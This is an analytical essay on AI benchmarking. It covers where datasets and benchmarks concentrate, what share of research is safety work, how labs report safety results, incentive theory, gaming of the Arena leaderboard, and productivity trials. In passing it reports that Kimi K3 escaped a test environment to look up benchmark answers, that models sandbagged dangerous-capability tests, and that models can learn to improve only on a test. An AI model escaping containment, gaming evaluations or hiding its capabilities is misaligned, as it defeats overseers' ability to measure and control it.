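Researchers who valued performance also tended to measure it on the same few datasets. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, used Papers With Code, an online catalogue that links papers to the datasets they use. For each research task, such as face recognition, they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure that economists use for income inequality. A coefficient of 0 means that papers use all the datasets equally often, and 1 means that they use only one:

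Gini = (sum of differences in use between all pairs of datasets) / ((*n* − 1) × total uses)

Here *n* is the number of datasets. Suppose a task has four datasets, one with 70 uses and the others with 10 each. Three of the six pairs differ by 60 uses and the other three do not differ, so the coefficient is 180 / (3 × 100), or 0.60. The median for all tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. After adjustment for the size and age of each task, the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. In language processing the rise was smaller, and it did not appear in some versions of the analysis.

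In one study of 43,140 dataset uses, more than half involved datasets from twelve institutions, mostly elite Western ones. Researchers also often borrowed datasets from other tasks. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation tested their systems on datasets designed for that task.

Volunteers and automatic searches built the catalogue, which could list a paper as using a dataset just because the dataset's name appeared several times. Koch and colleagues removed uses where the paper and the dataset had no task in common. They also assigned each dataset to its last author's institution, which leaves out collaborators elsewhere. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found a similar pattern. The top 10% of language datasets and the top 5% of vision datasets had as many papers as all the others in their fields combined. But this study used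 the same catalogue, so it would share many of its errors.

Some concentration is useful because researchers can compare methods only if they test them on the same data. But it also makes the choices of a few institutions very influential. Companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the sole funders of four of the eight leading face recognition datasets. One of the four, MS-Celeb-1M, was withdrawn after a privacy controversy.

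### Safety's share of research papers

Safety research has grown quickly at the main machine-learning conferences. A recent count used a language model to identify safety papers from the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

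The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University found a much lower figure of 2%. The news site Semafor first reported it in 2024, along with figures of 5% for American research and 1% for Chinese research between 2017 and 2021. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* later extended the data to the end of 2023 and again found about 2%, or roughly 45,000 articles since 2018.

A third count, in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), searched conference papers for keywords related to responsible AI.

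| Count | Papers covered | What it includes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI articles of all kinds, 2018–2023 | Safety in a broad sense, including bias, explainability and robustness | About 2% |
| Conference count | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2026 | Safety of advanced AI and misalignment, with fairness and truthfulness in separate classes | 0.3%, rising to 8.3% |
| AI Index | AAAI, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2025 | Privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety | About 8%, roughly flat |

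Differences in definition cannot explain why ETO's figure is so much lower than 8.3%. ETO counts any research focused on making AI systems work as intended in real conditions with minimal side effects. This definition is broader than the conference count's, so it should produce a higher share. It did at first, since ETO's average of 2% is well above the conference count's 0.3% for 2019.

The reversal comes from differences in the samples and dates. If 45,000 articles are 2% of the total, ETO's collection contains more than two million and covers a far wider range of work than three selective conferences publish. ETO's data also end in 2023, just before the conference count rose especially fast. The difference between 2% and 8.3% is therefore weak evidence of growth. The rise within the conference count is better evidence because the definition and the conferences stayed the same.

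Classification errors could still affect that rise. A constant rate of false positives cannot explain much of it, because the language model labelled only 0.3% of papers as safety research in 2019. Such errors could therefore add at most about 0.3 percentage points to the share in any year. But the error rate may have grown if words like "alignment" became more common in papers that mainly improve capability. Some of the growth also depends on what counts as safety research. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 concern interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and only nine concern AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a misaligned model.

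The AI Index's flat share of about 8% is consistent with the rise. Its categories include large older fields such as fairness and privacy, so one kind of safety research can grow while the share of the others falls. Keyword searches and language models will also classify many papers differently. The two figures of about 8% are similar mostly by coincidence.

Counts of what companies publish are harder to interpret. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by their titles alone. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. But titles give limited information about content, and blog posts are not directly comparable to papers. Safety's share at Anthropic could also fall because the company publishes more about its products,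 even if it does as much safety research as before.

### Which benchmarks companies advertise

Many people learn what a new model can do from its release announcement. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark in the announcements of 139 models that 11 companies and research groups released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% were each reported by only one developer and 38.5% for only one model. A reader comparing two new models will often find few benchmarks reported for both.

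This variety is compatible with the concentration Koch and colleagues found in research papers, because in both cases a few tests appear very often and most appear rarely. The mathematics contest AIME 2025 appeared in 46.8% of the announcements studied, while the tenth most common benchmark appeared in 24.5%.

Developers release models at very different rates, so a simple count would favour the tests preferred by the busiest ones. Baack and colleagues instead ranked benchmarks by:

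popularity = √(number of developers × number of releases)

A benchmark that one developer highlights in 20 releases scores 4.5, while one that five developers highlight in a total of ten releases scores 7.1. AIME 2025 scored highest, followed by GPQA Diamond (a subset of the GPQA science questions) and the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench.

Baack and colleagues put mathematics at 41.7% of highlights among the 15 most popular benchmarks, but this figure appears to be its share of category labels, regardless of how often companies highlighted each benchmark. The 15 benchmarks have 24 labels between them, because some belong to several categories, and ten of those labels are for mathematics. One of the ten belongs to GPQA Diamond, even though the study's breakdown of that benchmark lists only chemistry, physics and biology questions. Only four of the 15 benchmarks test mathematics alone: two editions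 of AIME, the HMMT 2025 competition, and MATH. Mathematics is clearly prominent, but 41.7% is a poor estimate of its share of companies' claims.

#### One test under many labels

Companies also disagree about what a benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it did.

| Developer | Labels for LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|
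| xAI | Coding, later "Cost-efficient Intelligence" |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | Reasoning or agent-related skills |
| Mistral | Reasoning |
| Alibaba | Instructions, "post-training" or "text" |

Some of these labels are defensible, since writing a program takes reasoning. But a high score under "reasoning" suggests a much wider ability than the same score under "coding". Two companies that report the same test under different labels can also appear to have made progress on different abilities.

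#### Benchmarks written by industry

The people who write the benchmarks increasingly work for companies. The table lists author affiliations for the benchmarks that developers highlighted in 2025.

| Benchmarks | Authors from industry | Authors from academia |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks | 43.9% | 39.0% |
| Those published in 2025 | 49.3% | 33.0% |
| Those published in 2025 and highlighted by Western developers | 64.5% | 27.9% |

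These figures count authors, so a benchmark with hundreds of them affects the result more than one with five. They are also weak evidence of a trend, because all the announcements date from 2025. A company may publish a benchmark alongside a model and stop using it a year later. Older benchmarks of this kind would then be missing from the announcements, and the newest group would look unusually commercial even if nothing had changed.

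The same problem affects the figures on benchmarks that developers write for their own models. Baack and colleagues found 36 of these, including ten from OpenAI. About 53% of the 36 dated from 2025, compared with 28.1% of all the benchmarks. Whether or not these benchmarks are becoming more common, a company that announces its score on its own test controls both the questions and how the result is publicized.

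New benchmarks also reflect a change in what companies want to sell. All 12 benchmarks for strategic planning and seven of the 13 for using several tools dated from 2025. Mathematics and coding appeared in a declining share of announcements during the year, while AI agents' skills appeared in a growing share.

Baack and colleagues also argue that criticism of a benchmark has little effect on its popularity. Their example is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which received more than 60% of its mentions after FutureHouse published a critical check of its answers in July 2025. This is weak evidence, because HLE was still new and about half of the year remained, so companies might have used it even more without the criticism.

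### Safety results in announcements and system cards

None of the 231 benchmarks addressed safety, according to Baack and colleagues. For instance, they found no test of resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. The finding applies only to announcements, since the study left out system cards, where companies usually put safety results. It also depends on the categories, which a single author assigned before discussing them with the others. For example, Baack and colleagues classify SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions and one of the 15 most popular benchmarks, under factuality, while the AI Index lists it among safety and responsible AI benchmarks.

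The AI Index checked whether the developers of seven leading models had reported results on nine common capability benchmarks and nine safety or responsible AI benchmarks.

| Model | Capability benchmarks reported | Safety and responsible AI benchmarks reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
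| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Developers of seven models reported 36 of 63 possible capability results but only five of 63 possible safety results, so no safety benchmark could be used to compare all seven. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with more than two safety results.

Stanford HAI cautions that the empty entries do not necessarily mean companies ignore safety. Developers run internal tests and hire people to attack their models, but they rarely publish results on a common set of benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks also affects the size of the gap. The capability list is mostly tests that companies already like to report, while several of the safety tests date from 2024 or earlier. A company that reports many newer safety tests could still have an empty safety column. Grok 4.1 has no entries on either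 list, so an empty safety column does not by itself show that a developer favours capability.

Independent testers such as Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Arena mostly evaluate reasoning, coding, mathematics and image handling. They evaluate qualities such as fairness less, which Stanford HAI attributes partly to the difficulty of scoring something that means different things in hiring and in medicine.

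#### The same safety test, reported differently

Even when companies use the same safety test, their results may not be comparable. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used a list of 28 criteria called STREAM to check how reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro described tests of knowledge relevant to chemical and biological weapons.

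Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model must find faults in laboratory procedures. Google gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no labelled confidence intervals. No report therefore showed both how precise its result was and how the model compared with experts.

The format of the questions also affected the results. When OpenAI asked its models to choose a single correct answer, o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1. SecureBio, which made the test, later used its recommended format, in which a model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. This dangerous capability therefore seemed to have stopped growing when measured in the first format, but to have grown considerably when measured in the second.

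Every report failed to meet the same seven criteria. For example, none gave a sample question, fully described how testers tried to get the best performance from the model, or specified what result would have changed the company's conclusion. Sample questions are especially useful for private tests. Anthropic described one set of 33 questions as covering knowledge of biological weapons, so readers can't tell whether a model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps.

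Applying the criteria took judgement. Two analysts independently assessed most of the tests, all three authors discussed disagreements, and the companies could comment on the results. The reports came out before STREAM existed, so the companies could not have followed it. But Reed and colleagues chose companies that already disclosed more than most, so safety reporting elsewhere in the industry was probably worse.

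#### Transparency in 2025 and system cards in late 2026

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose about their models, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and the effects of models after release. The 18-point drop does not show that a typical company withdrew that much information, because an average can also fall when an index adds less open companies or stricter criteria.

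Some documents from late 2026 include more about safety. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes the test of whether a model stays within its permitted target, so at least one company now reports a propensity result where the public will see it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon also include safety tests.

Despite these examples, the problem that the AI Index identified remains, because each company still relies heavily on its own tests. Readers can compare GPT-6 Astra's result with that of OpenAI's earlier model, but not with Claude or Gemini, whose developers did not report results on that test. Buyers can therefore learn more than they could a year ago about how one company's models have changed, but they still have little basis for deciding which company's model is safest.

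## Why some measures come to dominate

Companies publish far more comparable results on capability than on safety. A general explanation from economics for such imbalances is that people rewarded for one part of a job may neglect the parts that nobody measures. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out when this happens.

### A worker with two tasks

One example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drill the tested skills and spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching writing. Which side is right depends on whether putting more effort into the tested skills leaves teachers with less for the rest.

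In a simplified version of the model, a worker puts effort *x* into measured work and *y* into unmeasured work. The employer pays *w* for each unit of measured work. Nobody pays for the unmeasured work, but the worker cares about it and gets satisfaction worth *v* from each unit. The effort itself has a cost:

cost = (x² + y²)/2 + θxy

The number θ (theta), between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks affect each other. When it is positive, effort on one task makes the other more tiring, as when both have to fit into the same working day. When it is negative, effort on one makes the other easier, as when teaching spelling helps with teaching writing.

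The worker adds effort to each task until another unit would cost as much as it brings in. This gives two equations, x + θy = w and y + θx = v, with the solution:

x = (w − θv) / (1 − θ²)

y = (v − θw) / (1 − θ²)

The table shows what happens when *v* is 1 and the employer raises the reward for measured work from 1 to 1.6.

| θ | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (tasks compete) | Rises from 0.67 to 1.47 | Falls from 0.67 to 0.27 |
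| 0 (no effect on each other) | Rises from 1.0 to 1.6 | Stays at 1.0 |
| −0.5 (tasks help each other) | Rises from 2.0 to 2.8 | Rises from 2.0 to 2.4 |

If the tasks compete and the reward reaches 2, the worker stops doing unmeasured work altogether.

A sensible employer would take this into account. If the measure is perfectly accurate, the reward that is best for employer and worker together is:

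best reward = value of measured work − θ × value of unmeasured work

Suppose a unit of either kind of work is worth 2 to the employer. The best reward for a unit of measured work is 2 if the tasks do not affect each other, 1 if they compete (θ = 0.5) and 3 if they help each other (θ = −0.5). When tasks compete and one of them cannot be measured, the only way to encourage it through pay is to reward the other one less. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when some of the work can be measured well. They also suggest giving the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people.

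Rewards for capability scores crowd out safety work only if capability work and safety work compete for resources, as they do when a company has to divide a fixed amount of computing power or staff time between them. A separate safety team avoids the competition for staff time but may still have to compete for computing power. Capability also helps safety work in some ways. For example, OpenAI used AI agents to find broken tasks in a coding benchmark.

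Safety research has grown rapidly at the main machine-learning conferences, which is evidence that it has not been severely crowded out of published work. But the rewards for safety research probably rose over the same period, and papers reveal little about how companies divide their resources. AI research also has no single employer who could set the best reward. Reviewers, investors, customers and governments each reward different things, and none of them bears the full consequences of what the others neglect.

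### Reviewers and record scores

Researchers need publications, and many believe that reviewers want to see a record score. Eriksson and colleagues quote one critic's complaint that the field is "turning into a giant leaderboard, where publication depends on numbers and little else".

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue that this is especially hard on unfamiliar ideas. Someone who proposes a new approach has to make it work and also match systems that engineers have been tuning for years. For instance, researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical methods dominated for many years afterwards.

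Their best-documented case is "Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014), which describes how one neural network can learn to produce realistic images by trying to fool another. The paper did not claim to produce better images than existing methods, and one reviewer thought it might not be strong enough for the conference. The organisers accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

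The case shows that a paper could succeed without a record score, although at least one reviewer had doubts. The translation example is also ambiguous, because neural networks would have struggled on the computers of 1997 regardless of how they were judged. Famous late successes are a biased sample, since people tend to forget the unfashionable ideas that deserved to fail. A better test would be to send reviewers the same paper with and without a record score and compare their verdicts.

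### Investors, customers and the Arena leaderboard

Companies also use benchmark scores as advertising. *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests*, a 2024 investigation by The Markup, reports that Google's chief executive announced that a Gemini model had scored 90.0% on the exam benchmark MMLU. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg soon boasted that a Llama model had scored about 82%. According to The Markup, companies want such figures to impress consumers, investors and other researchers.

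Established benchmarks survive criticism partly because they come with past results. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told The Markup that a widely used benchmark is hard to abandon because people want to compare new models with old ones. A better test starts without past results, so its first users give up that comparison.

These examples are good evidence of what companies think their audience wants, though they do not show that investors or customers act on the scores. Companies have still gone to considerable trouble to raise their scores, as Meta did on Arena.

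#### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta advertised its Llama 4 Maverick model with an Arena rating of 1,417, earned by what it called "an experimental chat version". Arena complained that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to voters (Willison, 2025). Arena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The version Meta released to the public did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o, when Arena tested it.

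Yann LeCun later told the Financial Times, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he explained that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

#### Private tests and the best of many

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million Arena contests involving 243 models. It found that Arena let some developers test several unnamed variants privately and publish a rating only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories.

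Picking the highest of several ratings inflates a score even when all the variants are equally good. If the ratings vary by chance around the same average, in a normal distribution:

expected highest rating = average + *k* × standard deviation

Here *k* is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena by submitting two identical copies of a small model. The copies were rated 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model were rated 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

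LMArena, which runs the website, correctly replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap. The gap between their ratings is therefore probably due to chance. But a developer that can keep the higher rating and drop the lower one benefits from such chance differences.

The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated it and report about 100 points for ten variants in one passage but about 50 points for 20 variants in another. By the formula above, those gains would require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily, and puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. With 3,000 votes, chance alone gives the scores of equally good models a standard deviation of roughly six points,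 so LMArena's estimate is reasonable for the part of the gain that comes from luck.

New votes after a model's release gradually remove the part of its gain that came from chance, as LMArena says, but not the part that came from choosing the variant Arena's voters actually like best. LMArena considers this choice good because it helps developers find their best model. Willison thinks LMArena's first response to the study missed the point that the policy encourages companies to game the system. Llama 4 supports his view, since the variant that voters liked was not the model Meta released to the public.

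Developers can also train on the requests that Arena users type. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to Arena itself. Still, the experiment is clear evidence that a model can improve greatly on this style of test without becoming much better in general.

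Some of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, a company that competes on Arena. LMArena denies favouring anyone and says that every developer may test as many variants as its system can handle. Even under equal rules, large companies gain more because they have more variants to test. LMArena promised to mark a rating as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. Singh and colleagues wanted a limit of about three variants and a ban on withdrawing scores.

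### Rewards that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning favours measurable skills more directly than advertising does, because it requires a score for each of a model's many attempts at a task. If a person needed five minutes to grade each attempt, grading a million would take more than 40 years of full-time work. A program that runs the model's code against a set of tests can grade them in a small fraction of that time.

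*Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes how Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving its existing model Kimi K3 much more of this later training, in hundreds of subject areas at once. The company had to build a shared system to check the quality of its training tasks. It reports gains in every area and presents its results on coding benchmarks first, where strict automatic tests determine whether the model has succeeded.

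A task with an automatic check can serve as a benchmark, as training material or as a template for similar training tasks. Skills that can be checked automatically therefore tend to improve faster and give developers scores to advertise. METR's finding that models do much worse on work requiring judgement is consistent with this, although that work may just be harder.

Rewards can be automated without correct answers, as when OpenAI used users' thumbs-up ratings to train GPT-4o. There is pressure to use anything that easily produces a score, including users' approval.

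Lotfi and colleagues argue that safety faces a deeper obstacle. People have to agree on criteria before they can judge whether a system is aligned, whereas whether a program works does not depend on who evaluates it. This describes sycophancy and fairness well, but it applies less to tests like OpenAI's check on whether a model stays within its permitted target, where a computer can compare the model's actions with its permissions. The training methods used for coding could therefore also improve some safety properties, though there is a risk, which Kutasov and colleagues found, that models improve only on the test.

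Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that raising scores is expensive, but developers know much better how to do it than how to create meaningful benchmarks for the best models. A company with money to spend will therefore often get a more predictable return from raising its score on an existing test than from creating a new one.

### Fast and cheap tests

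Eriksson and colleagues note that developers see benchmarks as relatively cheap and quick, and can run them regularly while building a model. Frequent results can influence everyday decisions. A trial of a chatbot's effect on loneliness might need thousands of participants and several weeks, and the developer may have made hundreds of changes to the model by the time it ends.

Low cost does not fully explain why some measures dominate, though, because the leading capability tests are no longer cheap. Artificial Analysis reports a cost of $26.54 per task for Claude Fable 5.2, so a run of 1,000 such tasks would cost $26,540. Companies keep paying for such tests, which suggests that speed and automatic scoring matter more to them than price.

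### Capability thresholds and a deliberately lower score

Governments also create demand for capability scores. Eriksson and colleagues note that, under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks help to identify models that pose a systemic risk and to show that high-risk systems are accurate, robust and secure. Leading developers have adopted their own safety policies that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities.

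Such thresholds encourage companies to measure capability, but not necessarily to raise the score, since a high score can bring new obligations. A company might hide what its model can do. Eriksson and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did worse on tests of dangerous capabilities when researchers instructed them to, while keeping their scores on tests of harmless capabilities.

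Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, and Moonshot published the results (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
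| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

Moonshot lost its lead over DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, on this test because of the removal. A company that cared only about capability scores would not have done this. But the loss was small, since the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. General programming skill probably accounts for much of the remaining improvement, which would make it difficult to train an excellent coding model that is poor at hacking. The removal may also be reversible, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further.

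Moonshot had reasons to look careful. In August, K3 had escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Government testers had found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks during their evaluation, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The White House had also accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips. The case suggests that outside pressure can change whether a high or low score counts as good, but it is rare. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the section on hacking unusual for a launch post, which mostly lists benchmark gains.

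### Attempts to steer the field with new metrics

If scores direct research, someone who wants different research could create different scores. *Devising ML Metrics*, a guide from the Center for AI Safety, follows this strategy and begins, "Metrics drive the ML field." The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, helped create MMLU and other popular benchmarks, so the guide also offers an insider's account of what makes a benchmark popular.

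| Advice | Reason |
|---|---|
| Report a single number | People cannot remember a dozen |
| Start with low scores | Researchers ignore problems that look nearly solved |
| Show that a new method can raise the score | Researchers want to see that progress is possible |
| Provide software that is easy to use | Researchers may otherwise give up |
| Avoid human grading | It is expensive, and academics need ethical approval for it |
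| Use a few thousand questions | Researchers need to detect a one-point improvement |

The advice about size shows how demanding these conditions are. For two models that answer the same questions, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference is approximately:

questions needed = 7.84 × share of questions that only one model gets right / 0.01²

The test needs about 3,900 questions if that share is 5%, and about 15,700 if it is 20%. A multiple-choice test can be that large, but it would be much harder to build one that size from long conversations or elaborate scenarios, like those in CompanionBench and Anthropic's honeypots.

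The guide is probably right about what researchers adopt, but following it would exclude much of what is hardest to measure about safety and relationships. A rare disaster is hard to see when results are averaged into a single number, and a ban on human grading rules out asking people how a chatbot has affected them. Even an organisation devoted to safety therefore has a reason to favour tests that resemble capability benchmarks. Scores on ETHICS, an earlier dataset that Hendrycks helped to create, closely tracked general capability.

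The centre also offered $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks through its SafeBench contest, half of what contributors to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) could win for difficult questions. HLE was very widely adopted, but it tests capability rather than safety.

For safety benchmarks, the problem seems to be adoption more than supply. A survey cited by Eriksson and colleagues found that about 46% of the relevant safety benchmarks dated from 2023, and that 15 new datasets appeared in the first two months of 2024. But Stanford HAI found that companies rarely report results on the same ones.

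The two-task model suggests that a new benchmark makes neglected work measurable, but researchers still gain little from doing that work unless someone rewards good scores. DARPA's speech contests gave the winning team grants, while a prize like SafeBench pays the people who write a benchmark, not those who later do well on it. Some of the winning benchmarks might also have been written without the prize money. To find out what prizes for benchmarks achieve, researchers would have to compare how often developers use the winners and similar benchmarks that won nothing.

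Lotfi and colleagues propose making scores less important instead. They want conferences to protect space for work that cannot be compared on a benchmark, and funders to support projects for longer. This is closer to Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution for unmeasurable work, but as with the early grants that DARPA gave without conditions, funders may struggle to tell good work from bad.

### Ease of measurement or demand

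Capability may dominate because it is easier to measure or because users want it. The choice of mathematics benchmarks favours the first explanation. AIME 2025 appeared in almost half of the announcements that Baack and colleagues studied, although few customers need help with competition problems. Its answers are whole numbers, which a computer can mark instantly. A company might still use it as a sign of general reasoning ability, which customers do want.

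Ease of measurement is a much weaker explanation for the absence of safety results from company announcements. A computer can also mark multiple-choice questions about misconceptions or dangerous knowledge, and researchers told The Markup that the large companies test extensively for safety and bias even when they don't advertise the scores. Companies may leave the results out because they are unflattering or because they expect few readers to care.

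Demand also fits the changes in what companies advertised during 2025, when agent skills became more prominent relative to mathematics as companies began to sell agents. People can want more capable models and still care about safety. A customer who buys a better coding model benefits directly, while the victims of a cyberattack carried out with the same model are usually other people. Buyers may therefore choose the more capable product even if most of them would vote for stricter safety rules.

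On this evidence, ease of measurement largely determines which capabilities become headline scores, and demand better explains why capability gets more attention than safety. Researchers could test the explanation based on demand by showing business customers the prices and capability scores of several models, and giving a randomly chosen half of the customers equally clear safety scores as well. If the safety scores changed what customers bought, the lack of comparable safety measures would be an important reason that safety gets less attention. If they made no difference, better benchmarks alone would be unlikely to change what companies compete on.

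## Whether higher scores show up in real use

Benchmark scores are indirect evidence that a model will help with actual work, because the tests leave out the person using the model, the project they are working on and the time they spend checking the output. Researchers have therefore compared people working with and without AI, asked professionals to judge finished work, and studied what users do and report. In late 2026, AI systems also solved famous open problems in mathematics, which no benchmark could have included with an answer because none was known.

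### Trials with and without AI

The best-known trial is METR's, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes, in open-source projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not make AI look productive by splitting work into smaller pieces afterwards.

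The outcome was:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder. They took 34% longer in the raw data and 19% longer after adjusting for difficulty. The table shows what each forecast and result would mean for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of estimate | Change in time with AI | Time for the task |
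|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter | 80 minutes |
| Measurement | 19% longer | 119 minutes |

Even after doing the work, the developers misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points. They were fairly good at estimating task times in general, though, since their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

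The slowdown is less certain than the misjudgement, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The setting was also unusual. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for about five years, so they had a great deal of knowledge that the models lacked. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues think AI could still have saved time in unfamiliar code or small new projects.

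METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out zero effect, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the true effect.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks in case the coin flip required them to do those tasks without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

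If developers withhold the tasks that AI helps with most, a trial can greatly understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't speed up the rest. AI saves 25% of the total time. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving will be only 8%. Some withholding had already happened in the first trial. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had kept back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

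The second trial is therefore weak evidence about how much time AI saved, but it shows that many developers had come to value AI. The first trial is a reason not to treat that preference as proof that AI saved them time.

#### Trials in education

In education, trials have to separate what students can do with AI from what they have learned. A November 2026 Stanford review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues draws on a collection of 1,686 papers about AI in education, 52 of which met its standard for strong causal evidence. Of the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 were randomised trials or comparable designs, 97 passed a first screening by a language model, and 32 met the standard after researchers read them.

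Students generally learned more when they used AI to explain material or guide practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. In one study, American college students who had AI draft most of their essays handed in better essays while they had access to it, but the advantage disappeared when they later wrote one without it. A benchmark of essay writing would measure only the quality of the essays written with AI. In several other studies, students enjoyed learning with AI more but did not learn more, much as the developers in METR's study felt faster than they were.

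Most of the new studies took place at universities, and few followed students for more than a week or so. The review offers no evidence yet on whether AI produces lasting gains in learning.

### Work judged by professionals

Trials take months, so several groups have built benchmarks from professional work instead. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks, such as preparing a quote for medical equipment. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie.

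The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients, including animated advertisements and architectural drawings. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work and $140,000 in fees. Human evaluators judge whether a client would find the AI's version at least as good as the freelancer's.

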